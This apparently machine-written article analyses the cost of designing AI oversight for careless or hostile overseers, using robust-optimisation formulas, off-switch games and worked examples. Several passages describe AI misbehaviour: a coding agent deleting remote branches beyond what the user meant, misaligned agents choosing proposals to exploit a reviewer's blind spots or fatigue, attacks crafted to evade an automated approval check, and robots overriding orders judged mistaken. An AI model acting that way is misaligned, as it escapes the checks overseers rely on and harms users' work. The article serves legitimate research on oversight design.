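# Measuring the usefulness cost of worst-case assumptions about human overseers

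## What it means to assume the worst about an overseer

An overseer is a person who rates, approves, corrects or stops what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Many methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on an overseer, so they work only as well as the overseer does. To remove that dependence, some researchers assume that the overseer may be careless, mistaken or even malicious, and look for a system that behaves acceptably anyway. But such a system often makes poor use of a good overseer.

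An everyday case is the coding agent, a program in which a language model does programming work by itself, reading files, editing them and running commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, asked the developer by default to approve every file change and every command beforehand. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic called this default "purposefully conservative" and admitted that it kept developers from starting a large task and walking away. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, on most individual and team plans, an automated check now decides whether to approve actions unless the user chooses otherwise. The older arrangement is still available, and it is easier to use as an example.

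An agent that asks before every action is cautious about its own mistakes but optimistic about the developer, because asking adds safety only if the developer reads the command, understands it and means well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the agent had asked first and received approval, that approval could have come from a developer who had checked the list, a developer who clicked through the fortieth prompt of the afternoon without reading it, or a thief with the developer's password. An agent that has to behave acceptably in all of these cases can't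 rely much on the approval.

### The assumption in words and in symbols

A model of the overseer describes how that person behaves, using probabilities where needed. For example, one model might be that the developer stops nine in ten dangerous commands and approves nearly all harmless ones. The **nominal model** is the designer's best single estimate. The **ambiguity set** is the wider set of models the designer wants protection against, which might include the attentive developer, the one who clicks by reflex, and the thief. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, including when it asks the overseer and how far it trusts the answer.

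Write V(π, m) for the expected value of policy π when model m is the true one, m₀ for the nominal model and U for the ambiguity set. The nominally best policy makes V(π, m₀) as large as possible. The **robust policy** solves a different problem:

maximise over policies π the minimum over models m in U of V(π, m)

A policy's **worst-case value** is the lowest expected result it gets with any overseer in the set U. The worst-case approach chooses the policy for which this value is highest. That policy's expected result is then at least this high with every overseer in U. This guarantee doesn't cover overseers outside U, and because it applies only to expected results, a single session can still go badly.

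This way of setting up the problem comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the field, which studies decisions where the probabilities are themselves uncertain. (The survey counts losses instead of value, so its formula minimises a maximum.) It contrasts this with an older approach, proposed by Soyster in 1973, that lists the outcomes that could occur and guards against the single worst, without using probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues say the older approach can be too conservative for practical use because it treats every listed outcome alike. If a developer could conceivably approve a disastrous command, a designer following Soyster plans as though they will. The formula above instead has the designer calculate the expected result using the worst believable rate of such approvals.

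An average-case objective drops the minimum and maximises V(π, m₀) alone. The resulting policy performs best with the overseer the designer expects, but it has no protection if that estimate is wrong.

A quantile aim is in between. The designer picks a tolerated failure share, perhaps 5 percent, and looks for the policy with the highest value v such that the result is at least v in 95 percent of cases. Unlike the worst-case aim, this requires a probability for each kind of overseer. It also doesn't account for how bad the remaining 5 percent of cases are. If the thief falls in that 5 percent, a policy that hands the thief everything scores as well as one that does not. Some of the work that Kuhn and colleagues describe combines the two aims by optimising a quantile under the worst distribution in a set.

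Engineers who run large web services know that a quantile that looks safe for one call can mislead when a request depends on many. *Tail Scale*, an essay on slow responses, gives the example of a request that depends on eighteen separate calls, each of them fast 99 times in 100. The chance that at least one is slow is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^18, or about one in six. At forty calls it is about one in three. The same arithmetic applies to approvals if the errors are independent, so an overseer who is right about 99 prompts in 100 will often be wrong at least once in a long session.

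The appeal of maximising a minimum is partly psychological. Kuhn and colleagues connect the criterion with ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. In Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, people choose between betting on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls and betting on an urn whose mix they don't know. Many prefer the first, even though the second may offer equal or better odds. However, this preference gives a designer no reason to think that developers are careless or hostile.

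### Separate reasons for expecting the worst

People in AI safety who argue from the worst case often have quite different reasons for doing so. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished these reasons, partly because he had just noticed himself confusing two of them.

One reason to assume the worst is that something is optimizing against you. Shlegeris expects that if ten clever people searched a harmful AI system's proposals for hidden traps, the system would come up with one that all ten missed. The rarity of disastrous actions offers no reassurance, because the system is looking for exactly those actions.

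Things can also go badly without an opponent, because most of the options are bad. Training is not aimed at producing a harmful AI model, but if most of the models it could produce are harmful, it will probably produce one of them. The risk depends on how common the bad options are, so if half of the candidates were safe, the chance of a safe result would be a half. Shlegeris had confused this risk with the risk from an opponent, which depends on whether any loophole exists rather than on how many there are.

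A third kind of pessimism is a working method. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though they don't think most messages are intercepted. The assumption is simple to reason with, and a scheme that works under it also works under milder ones.

Then there is the question of where effort does most good. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve in the amount of safety work done. Extra work then changes the outcome most in worlds where the odds are about even, and hardly at all where success or failure is nearly certain. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect. (The same reasoning sends a pessimist to worlds that are better than they expect.)

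The last main reason is that many unlikely failures add up. In Shlegeris's example, a terrorist joins the team of overseers whose labels train a powerful AI system and poisons the data. He doesn't find this very likely, but he guesses that a hundred other scenarios are about as plausible, and he thinks it's worth some people's time to prevent them. A commenter pointed out that much more ordinary sources, such as a disgruntled employee, a software bug or one intern's mistake, could cause the same damage.

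Shlegeris passes on a suggestion from Mary Phuong to distinguish believing that things will go badly from directing effort at the cases where they do. The cryptographer's method and the argument about effort both concern where to direct effort. They can justify studying malicious overseers, but they aren't evidence that overseers are malicious, so they can't by themselves justify shipping a product that treats its users as malicious.

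The comparison with cryptography also obscures a loss of usefulness. Encryption barely burdens an honest sender when nobody is listening, but an agent that disregards approvals because some are fraudulent is much less useful to an honest developer. Under a policy that copes with the thief, the competent developer's result still stays above the guaranteed minimum, but it may be far worse than what that developer could have had.

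The other three reasons do bear on what to believe about people. If most approvals are bad, a low opinion of approvals is accurate and belongs in the nominal model. The adding-up argument is a reason to list many ways oversight can fail and sum their probabilities, which is a more careful calculation but still an average-case one. Only the presence of an opponent justifies using the minimum in the formula. The opponent may be the overseer, as with the thief, or it may be the AI system on the other side of the prompt, even if the overseer is decent.

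### A searching AI and a tired reviewer

Suppose a reviewer is reliable except that they always approve one rare type of harmful command. If harmful proposals reach the reviewer by accident, few will be of that type, so this blind spot barely affects the reviewer's average performance. But if an AI system can find the blind spot and chooses proposals because they will pass, nearly all of its harmful proposals can be of that type, however rare it would otherwise be.

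Even a search without malice can have this effect. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt once argued that a reviewer who can tell good plans from bad ones can be paired with a search procedure to find good plans, however rare they are. *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* records the exchange that followed. A commenter called JBlack replied with the example of a reviewer who passes a harmful plan one time in a million. If there are a hundred bad plans for each good one, the good plans that pass outnumber the bad by about 10,000 to 1. But if there are 10^50 bad plans for each good one, the bad plans that pass the same reviewer outnumber the good by 10^44 to 1. Steinhardt replied that an error rate sets no fixed limit, since one can check twice and combine several sources of information. JBlack answered that the checks are not independent, which seems the stronger point for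 human reviewers. A developer who doesn't know what a command does still won't know on a second reading, and a colleague with the same training may not know either.

How much search is going on depends on why the agent proposes harmful actions at all. Anthropic lists four causes:

- overeagerness, where the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow
- honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a private test copy
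- prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads
- misalignment, where the agent pursues a goal of its own

Nobody is studying the reviewer when an agent is overeager or makes an honest mistake, the two problems Anthropic mainly tuned its automated check to catch. An attacker who plants instructions may well be studying the reviewer, and so may a misaligned agent, although Anthropic wrote that it did not see misaligned agents of this sort in practice at the time.

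A reviewer, human or automated, has no single miss rate, because the rate depends on how carefully the actions under review were chosen to get past it. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, built attacks designed to get past Anthropic's check, and the check still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns against treating that figure as the miss rate on real traffic, where very few actions are so carefully chosen.

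Limiting retries makes it harder for an agent to keep rewording its attempts until one gets past the reviewer. After three refusals in a row or twenty in total, the check returns control to the developer, or ends the session if no developer is present. If each reworded attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 14 percent with three attempts and about 64 percent with twenty. A cap on attempts therefore improves safety even if the reviewer gets no better.

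A reviewer's tiredness does not by itself call for a worst-case assumption. In a study that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, people stopped about 17 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent once they had seen fifty or more prompts. They missed far more than a reviewer with a rare blind spot would, but tiredness does not steer the agent towards harmful commands. The expected damage is roughly the number of dangerous proposals, times the share that the reviewer misses, times the harm each one does, and a designer can measure all of these and put them in the nominal model. A worst-case assumption becomes relevant only if something exploits the tiredness, for example an agent that waits until the sixtieth prompt to propose its harmful command.

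### When the worst case leaves nothing worth choosing

Steinhardt made the main objection to this approach in the comments under Shlegeris's essay. He doesn't oppose worst-case assumptions in general, and wrote his doctoral thesis about them, but he expects most of them to make the problem impossible. This worry draws on the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, under which no learning method predicts better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Someone who assumes nothing about the world therefore has no grounds for preferring any method. Similarly, if the ambiguity set contains overseers whose approvals bear no relation to what anyone wants, no rule for learning from approvals can do well against all of them. Steinhardt has more hope for assumptions supported by evidence, which he thinks will carry over quite far to stronger systems.

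Another commenter replied that it depends on how one states the goal, because good predictions in the worst case are impossible but low regret in the worst case is a sensible goal. Regret is the gap between what a policy achieves and the best anyone could have achieved knowing the true model. With a hopeless overseer, even the best achievable result is poor, so a policy can do badly and still have low regret. Aiming for low regret therefore avoids the impossibility but guarantees less, since a system with low regret may still not perform well enough.

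In a second exchange in the same comments, one participant remarked that the worst case is often easier to reason about than the average case. Steinhardt answered that the max-min solution may well be easier to find, but that people need an acceptable solution, and the max-min one is usually "unacceptably bad". The researcher who posts as davidad agreed, adding that finding the *best* policy for the worst case tends to be easier than finding the best policy on average, but that meeting a fixed standard in the worst case is necessarily harder than meeting it on average, since the average can't be lower than the minimum.

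For the coding agent, this means that a robust policy always exists but may be worthless. If the ambiguity set includes enough hostile developers, the best the agent can do against the worst of them is to read files and change nothing, which would preserve the guarantee but leave a product no one would use.

Steinhardt also observed that there is no single worst case, because a designer has to choose what to be pessimistic about. A designer can doubt a developer's attention without doubting their honesty, or allow for a stolen password while trusting that the real owner reads the prompts. Each such doubt adds models to U, so the guaranteed minimum can only stay level or fall. The **usefulness cost**, which is V(nominally best policy, m₀) − V(robust policy, m₀), usually rises, but by very different amounts for different doubts. Allowing for a tired developer might add a few extra confirmations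 before irreversible commands. Allowing for a stolen password might mean that the agent can never delete anything on a shared server, whoever asks. A designer therefore needs to know how much usefulness each doubt removes before adding it.

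## Stating which overseer failures the system must survive

A designer can't put a price on "the developer may be careless" without writing down what a careless developer does when a prompt appears. That takes a formula with one or two adjustable numbers, and a range for those numbers. Together they define the ambiguity set. (How wide to make the range is a problem of its own.)

Suppose the agent proposes a command that is worth w to the user, where w is positive if the command should run and negative if it should not. Let p(w) be the probability that the overseer approves it. For a perfect overseer, p(w) is 1 when w is positive and 0 when w is negative. Real overseers depart from this in at least five ways, and a guarantee has different requirements for each.

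### Five kinds of failure

The easiest failure to handle is random error, where the overseer gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε, whatever the question. Researchers often model the people who compare pairs of answers to train language models this way. A designer who knows ε can correct for the errors on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a method: take (1 − ε) times the training loss with the label as recorded, subtract ε times the loss with the label reversed, and divide by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero and the labels carry no information. A guarantee against random error therefore requires a limit on ε below 0.5, and more labels as ε approaches 0.5. At ε = 0.2, the top of the range that the guide considers normal, the designer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 2.8, times as many labels as with an error-free overseer.

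In a common refinement, the overseer errs less often when more is at stake. This "noisily rational" overseer approves a command with probability p(w) = 1/(1 + exp(−w/β)). The overseer almost never errs when β is near zero, and approves with probability close to one half when β is very large. For values in between, most errors are on commands that hardly matter.

Errors may also lean consistently one way. If the overseer judges every command to be worth w + b, b is their bias. A constant bias can do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports on reward models, which learn from human ratings to score an AI system's answers in place of a person. Shifting all the ratings by the same amount barely changed the reward models' accuracy, since it leaves the order of the answers mostly intact. Replacing half of the ratings with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy to 76 and 63 percent on two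 benchmarks, and replacing all of them lowered it to about chance.

Less regular biases are more dangerous. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied how small errors in a model of a person's behaviour affect the goals a machine infers from it. They proved that, for any set of observed actions, an arbitrarily small bias can make the inferred goal badly wrong. But the bias in their proof distorts exactly the actions in the data set, as an adversary would but an ordinary person would not. They also proved that the error in the goal grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, provided that behaviour responds smoothly to goals. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Their experiments with simulated biases and with human players of a lunar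 landing game fitted this more hopeful result.

A designer who can't describe the bias can still bound it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this for a system that penalises an action based on the difference between its score and a safe default's. If each score can be off by up to δ, the difference can be off by up to 2δ. A safety threshold needs a margin of that size, so the system will reject some harmless actions that fall within the margin.

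To model inattention, suppose the overseer reads a share r of the prompts and approves the rest unread. Then p(w) = (1 − r) + r × (the approval probability of a careful reader). The share r can fall as the workload grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers who face more agent activity than they can follow begin to trust the output, then approve by reflex, and eventually lose the skills they would need to judge it. The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on a system, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes, but awareness doesn't give them more time to review. A guarantee here needs a minimum value for r, so the designer has to limit the number of prompts. The number a system needs is hard to guess from its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison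 of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

An overseer of limited ability may read everything and still give two commands the same answer because they look alike, even if one is disastrous. More time and more prompts don't help. For a guarantee to hold, the system must either show this overseer something that distinguishes the two commands or not let their approval authorise such commands. Simple aids may not be enough. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested several simple ways of helping people check a model that they knew was right most of the time, and found no overall advantage. Showing arguments for both answers did help in one study when the model was wrong.

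Finally, the overseer may misuse the system on purpose. The usual assumption is that at most B of n judgements are false and that an opponent chooses which. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) applies this assumption to training data. If 200 of 10,000 comparisons concern one dangerous subject, random error at a rate of 2 percent spoils about four of those 200, while an opponent who can falsify 2 percent of all comparisons can spoil every one. The guarantee has to hold whichever judgements the opponent chooses, so the designer cannot rely on an average error rate.

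### When a machine gains by asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the smallest problem in which these differences matter. A machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the machine off. The machine's only aim is to do what is good for the person, but it is unsure what that is. Switching off is worth 0.

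The gain from asking is the expected result of asking, minus the better of acting at once and switching off:

G = E[p(w) × w] − max(E[w], 0)

where E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs about w. With a perfect overseer, G is never negative. The person lets through the good actions and stops the bad ones, so the machine loses nothing by waiting, and it gains something whenever it thinks both kinds are possible.

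Take a coding agent whose command is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2. Asking a perfect overseer is worth 8, so G is 6. The other overseers give quite different results:

| Overseer | How they answer | Expected result of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | approves only good commands | 8 |
| Randomly mistaken | wrong 10 percent of the time | 6.6 |
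| Biased towards approval | overrates every command by 20 | 8 |
| Biased towards refusal | underrates every command by 20 | 0 |
| Inattentive | reads one prompt in five, approves the rest | 3.2 |
| Limited in ability | understands half of the commands, refuses the rest | 4 |
| Hostile | approves only harmful commands | −6 |

With random error at rate ε, the gain from asking the overseer is 6 − 14ε. It reaches zero at an error rate of about 43 percent, beyond which the agent does better by ignoring the overseer. This threshold depends on how unsure the agent is. If the chance of harm is 2 percent instead of 20, the gain from asking even a perfect overseer is only 0.6, and an error rate of about 6 percent reduces it to zero. If asking itself carries no penalty, inattention can shrink the gain but can't make it negative, because approving without reading gives the same result as never asking.

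Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a general version for a machine whose beliefs about w follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

G = σ² × E[p′(w)] − |μ| × P(overruled)

Here p′(w) is how quickly approval becomes more likely as the action gets better, and P(overruled) is the chance that the person overrides the machine's action. The first term is what the machine gains because people's answers carry information, and the second is what it would lose if people overruled it at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because there is little uncertainty that the car should drive safely to the school, and whether the child presses the switch has little to do with how well the car is driving.

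A designer might respond by making the machine less certain, so that it always has an incentive to ask. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty increased its incentive to ask but lowered the value it produced, and that value fell more steeply when the machine had more actions to choose from.

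Too little uncertainty causes the opposite problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. When the machine kept only its best estimate of those tastes, it never deferred. They also showed that if asking carries any penalty, a machine that is certain of the person's wishes won't ask, even if the person is perfectly rational.

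Even an overseer who reasons flawlessly is not always worth asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, while the assistant knows only which of the two its code was written for. The old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one. The new code is worth 5 on the new system and −5 on the old one, which it crashes. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, the person does best by refusing on the old system and approving on the new one, for an average of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always asking does worse because the person doesn't know which code the assistant has. If the assistant could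 tell them, the average would rise to 2.

If the ambiguity set includes the hostile overseer from the table, the robust policy in this game is to act without asking, which guarantees 2 but makes the agent less obedient and no more careful. If the hostile person also sets the task, as a thief with a stolen password would, the chance of harm is no longer 20 percent, and inaction may again be the best policy. A designer who assumes the overseer may be malicious therefore has to specify whether that person controls only the answers or also the requests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left policies that are robust to a whole class of human behaviour to future work.

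### What blind obedience gives up

The off-switch game has one decision. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, looked at a person who gives a robot a long series of orders, some of them mistaken. They compared an obedient robot, which carries out each order, with one that treats the orders as evidence about what the person wants and does whatever best fits the evidence so far, even if that isn't the latest order.

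With a correct model of the person, the second robot does at least as well on average as the first in every round. The best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person never errs. In the long run, it follows an order only when the order is right. The gap between the two robots is the value lost by obeying. This gap is eventually larger for people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because their orders are poorer evidence.

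All of this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models left out some of what the person cared about, and these could do worse than blindly obedient ones. For example, a coding agent whose model covers speed and correctness, but not the fact that colleagues use the same server, would treat a sensible order to leave old files alone as a mistake. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes how such a robot goes on taking wrong actions indefinitely, even as it receives more orders. In the simulations, adding irrelevant considerations to the robot's model did much less damage. The robot was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one.

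Milli and colleagues found that a slightly cruder method of inference was safer. It picks the preferences that make the person's orders most likely, ignoring any prior assumptions about what people tend to want. A robot using this method obeys a first order whenever some possible set of preferences would make that order the best one, and its actions don't change if it misjudges how error-prone the person is. The theoretically best robot has neither property. The first property also gives the robot a way to test its model. It obeys for ten rounds and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing each order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing a consideration, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this test prevented most of the loss from missing considerations and did little harm otherwise.

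"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err towards obedience. Obedience protects the person against the robot's misunderstandings but exposes them to their own mistakes. An ambiguity set that covers only the person's mistakes will make obedience look worse than it is.

### Misjudging what a person can do

A person may fail to show what they want because they aren't able to. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of someone using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are difficult, and this person's best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. What the robot should learn from the attempt depends on what else it assumes the person could have done, which the paper calls the person's choice set.

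Suppose the robot assumes that the person could have made any movement, including one that spills nothing. Someone who wanted the coffee upright would have chosen that movement, so the robot infers that the person wants to spill. If it instead assumes that the person could only have done what they did or something clumsier, such as turning the cup right over, then spilling three quarters is the better choice for someone who wants the coffee upright, and the robot correctly infers that goal. If it assumes that the person had no alternative, the demonstration fits every goal equally well, and the robot learns nothing about what the person wants.

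Jonnavittula and Losey proved that, for a person who always picks their best available option, the worst result of overestimating the person's ability is that the robot becomes certain of the wrong goal, and the worst result of underestimating it is that the robot learns nothing. They recommend erring towards underestimation, which is sensible if the robot can ask for more help, but a robot that has learned nothing isn't useful either. The robot also can't just wait to see the full range of what the person can do, because people teach by showing their best. In one example with only two possible movements, the robot had at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations.

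Their own method compares each demonstration with simpler and slightly noisier versions of it. Ten students tried it on three tasks with a real robot arm, and it inferred their goals more accurately than a method that assumed the students could do anything. The test was small, and the method's settings may need adjusting for each new environment.

### The responsible human

Self-driving cars face a version of the problem in which a hostile overseer would leave no usable policy. A car that must avoid collisions with a driver who is trying to hit it has to keep a very large distance from everyone. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, replace that driver with a responsible one. (The human here shares the road with the machine and doesn't approve its actions, but the set would work the same way for an overseer.)

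The definition is a maximin, like the robust policy itself, but applied to the human. The driver considers the moves that they think the robot car might make, assumes the worst of them, and picks the actions that do best in that case. Three assumptions tie this down:

- The driver counts a collision as infinitely bad.
- The driver allows for the possibility that the robot will brake gently in a straight line.
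- If the driver can't guarantee their own safety, they at least take some action from a stated backup set, which in the experiments meant braking at no less than a certain rate while steering within 18 degrees either way.

Otherwise the driver may do anything. The designer doesn't have to know where the driver is going, how rushed they are or how they usually drive.

The robot's ordinary controller doesn't have to be safe, because a "shield" checks each action before the car takes it. The shield calculates every position the two cars could reach if the robot took the action and then braked while the driver did anything in the backup set. The robot takes the action only if none of those positions involves a collision and both cars end at rest. Otherwise, it brakes. Inala and colleagues proved that this prevents collisions with any driver who meets the assumptions.

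They tested it in simulated merges, crossings and left turns, with a controller that ignored other cars. Against simulated drivers, the shielded car never crashed and took only slightly longer than the same car without a shield. It was much faster than a conventional planner designed to avoid people, which still had some collisions. Then 18 people drove the other car from a keyboard, with instructions to put safety first but try to get there before the robot. This time the shielded car had some collisions, and the conventional planner was somewhat safer, though slower.

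If the calculation of reachable positions was sound, the proof implies that some of those people weren't responsible drivers in the required sense. Inala and colleagues had tuned the backup set on simulated drivers, as aggressively as they could without causing crashes, and they suggest tuning it to data from real people. A coding agent could use the same kind of set. Its designer might make the narrow, testable assumption that a developer may approve almost anything but will always stop a command when a plain warning says that it will erase a colleague's work.

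### Trusting some sources without knowing which

A designer with several sources of judgement need not assume anything about how the bad ones behave, provided that enough of the others are good. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) assume that at least s out of k sources are safe, without knowing which. Their sources are AI models, and the method requires the exact probability that each source would produce a given output, which nobody can supply for a human reviewer.

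The procedure picks one of the k sources at random and has it produce an output. It then finds the probability each source assigns to that output. The chance of accepting the output is the average of the s smallest probabilities divided by the average of all k. Suppose s is 2 and three sources assign an output probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01. The procedure then accepts the output with probability 0.015/0.31, or about 5 percent. If all three sources assigned it the same probability, the procedure would always accept it. After R rejected attempts, the procedure stops and returns nothing.

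The chance of a harmful output after R attempts is then at most R times the average for the safest s models, whatever the other models do and whatever one counts as harmful. If safe models produce a certain kind of hidden flaw once in a billion outputs, ten attempts raise the limit to one in a hundred million. The drawback is that the procedure sometimes abstains, and how often depends on how much the safe models overlap in what they would say. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 between those two, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9 to the power R, which is 35 percent after ten attempts and 12 percent after twenty. Ordinary language models may overlap far less than this on long answers, in which case the procedure almost always abstains.

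Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources, one of which produced pictures containing a hidden credit card number. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none. It abstained on 37 percent of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. The test was easy because the tampered source could be detected from the probability of one it assigned to its own picture. With 30 prompts, the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12 percent.

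The counting assumption carries over to people, although the sampling procedure doesn't. If at most one of three reviewers is dishonest, requiring two approvals ensures that at least one honest reviewer has agreed. However, the agent then does nothing whenever the reviewers can't agree. The honest reviewer who approved may also have missed the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that some attacks work on many models at once. Reviewers with the same training can likewise fail together.

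### Checking the set before using it

An ambiguity set can be large and still leave out the failure that happens. For example, the noisily rational formula gives a harmful command an approval probability of at most one half, whatever the value of β. Yet the testers in Anthropic's study, even when fresh, approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. A set that lets β range from a perfect overseer to a coin toss would therefore still exclude them. Adding the attention share r fixes this, since someone who reads one prompt in six will approve most of what they see.

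Mistaking one kind of failure for another can do more harm than the failure itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared machines that had a correct model of a person's irrationality with machines that assumed ordinary noise. The wrong assumption impaired learning far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one case, a simulated person who could see only a few steps ahead walked to a nearby reward because a better one was out of sight. A machine that modeled the person as merely noisy inferred that the nearby reward was about as good. To find failures missing from the set, the designer can take a record of real decisions, especially bad ones, and check whether any overseer in the set would have been likely to make them.

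The opposite mistake is to choose a set of overseers so broad that the agent can meet the requirement only by doing nothing. The designer can detect this by solving for the robust policy and checking whether the agent ever acts. If it doesn't, removing one type of overseer at a time will show which type is responsible. If removing the password thief restores most of the agent's usefulness, a second login check is probably a better defence against stolen passwords than an agent that treats every developer as a thief.

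## Calculating what the guarantee costs

Once a designer has settled on an ambiguity set, putting a price on the guarantee takes two policies and two overseers. Each policy has one expected result with the overseer the designer expects and another with the worst overseer in the set, which makes four numbers:

| | Expected overseer | Worst overseer in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Nominally best policy | A | B |
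| Robust policy | C | D |

The usefulness cost is A − C. The **protection gained** is D − B, the amount by which caution improves the worst result. Chemical engineers who design plants for uncertain conditions make the same comparison. *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs* (2025) calls the loss under expected conditions the "price of robustness", a term from the operations researchers Bertsimas and Sim.

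Neither difference can be negative, because by definition the nominally best policy does best with the expected overseer and the robust policy has the highest worst-case value. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) derives both inequalities for a class of control problems, but warns that policies learned by a computer only approximate the true optimum. So if a designer fills in the table from simulations and gets a difference clearly below zero, the search for one of the policies probably stopped before finding the best one.

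The worst overseer may differ from row to row. An agent that runs whatever the overseer approves may do worst with someone who approves everything, while an agent that waits for detailed instructions may do worst with someone who never replies. The designer therefore has to find the worst overseer separately for each policy. Testing the robust policy only against the overseer who is worst for the other policy can make D too high and exaggerate the protection.

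Planning for the worst case sometimes barely reduces expected performance. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compared robust and non-robust controllers for systems subject to random disturbances, using ten randomly generated problems and ambiguity sets of increasing size. The robust controller did far better in the worst case and hardly worse in the expected case. However, the problems were tiny, with two state variables and two time steps. A controller can also adjust how strongly it reacts by any amount, while an agent deciding whether to run a command has only two options.

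Several policies can also tie for the best worst-case value. Suppose the set contains an attentive developer and a thief who has the developer's password but not their phone. An agent that refuses every command guarantees a result of 0. An agent that asks for a code from the phone, and refuses only if the code is wrong, guarantees the same result but is also useful to the developer. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) recommends comparing tied policies outside the worst case and discarding any policy that never does better than another and sometimes does worse. If the designer fills in the table using the agent that always refuses, the usefulness cost will include a loss that the guarantee didn't require.

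The table leaves out some drawbacks of robust policies. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), which is about signal processing, also counts the extra computation and the lost opportunity to adapt. A robust policy tolerates uncertainty that better information might have removed, so the fair comparison may be with a policy that first finds out how good the overseer is.

### A reviewer who catches some of the bad actions

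Take an agent that proposes a long series of actions. Of these, 99 percent are good and bring 1 each, and 1 percent are bad and do harm of 200 each. A reviewer approves all the good ones and stops a share c of the bad ones, which is the reviewer's catch rate. The designer can either allow actions under review or refuse them all. Refusing is worth 0, and allowing is worth, on average per proposed action,

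0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 × (1 − c) = 0.99 − 2(1 − c)

Setting this to zero gives a break-even catch rate of 0.505. Suppose the designer expects a catch rate of 0.9 but wants a guarantee that holds even if the reviewer catches nothing. The table becomes:

| | Reviewer catches 90 percent | Reviewer catches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Allow under review | 0.79 | −1.01 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Refusing is the robust policy. Its usefulness cost is 0.79 per action, which is everything the agent was expected to contribute, and it gains 1.01 in protection.

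Now suppose the designer is confident that the catch rate is at least 0.6. Allowing is then worth at least 0.19, so it is both the nominally best policy and the robust one. The usefulness cost and the protection gained are both zero, but the designer still has a guarantee, because the policy they would have chosen anyway is worth at least 0.19 with every reviewer in the set.

As the designer lowers the bottom of the range from 0.6 towards 0, the usefulness cost stays at zero until the range reaches the break-even point, then jumps to 0.79. A set that starts at 0.5 is just past that point. With the worst reviewer in that set, allowing is worth −0.01, so the robust policy gives up 0.79 to avoid a loss of 0.01. The cost is the same for the set that starts at 0, where refusing avoided a loss of 1.01, so a designer couldn't distinguish the two precautions by cost alone.

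The protection gained is just as uninformative on its own. If the designer had expected a catch rate of 0.52, refusing would still avoid a worst-case loss of 1.01 but would give up only 0.03.

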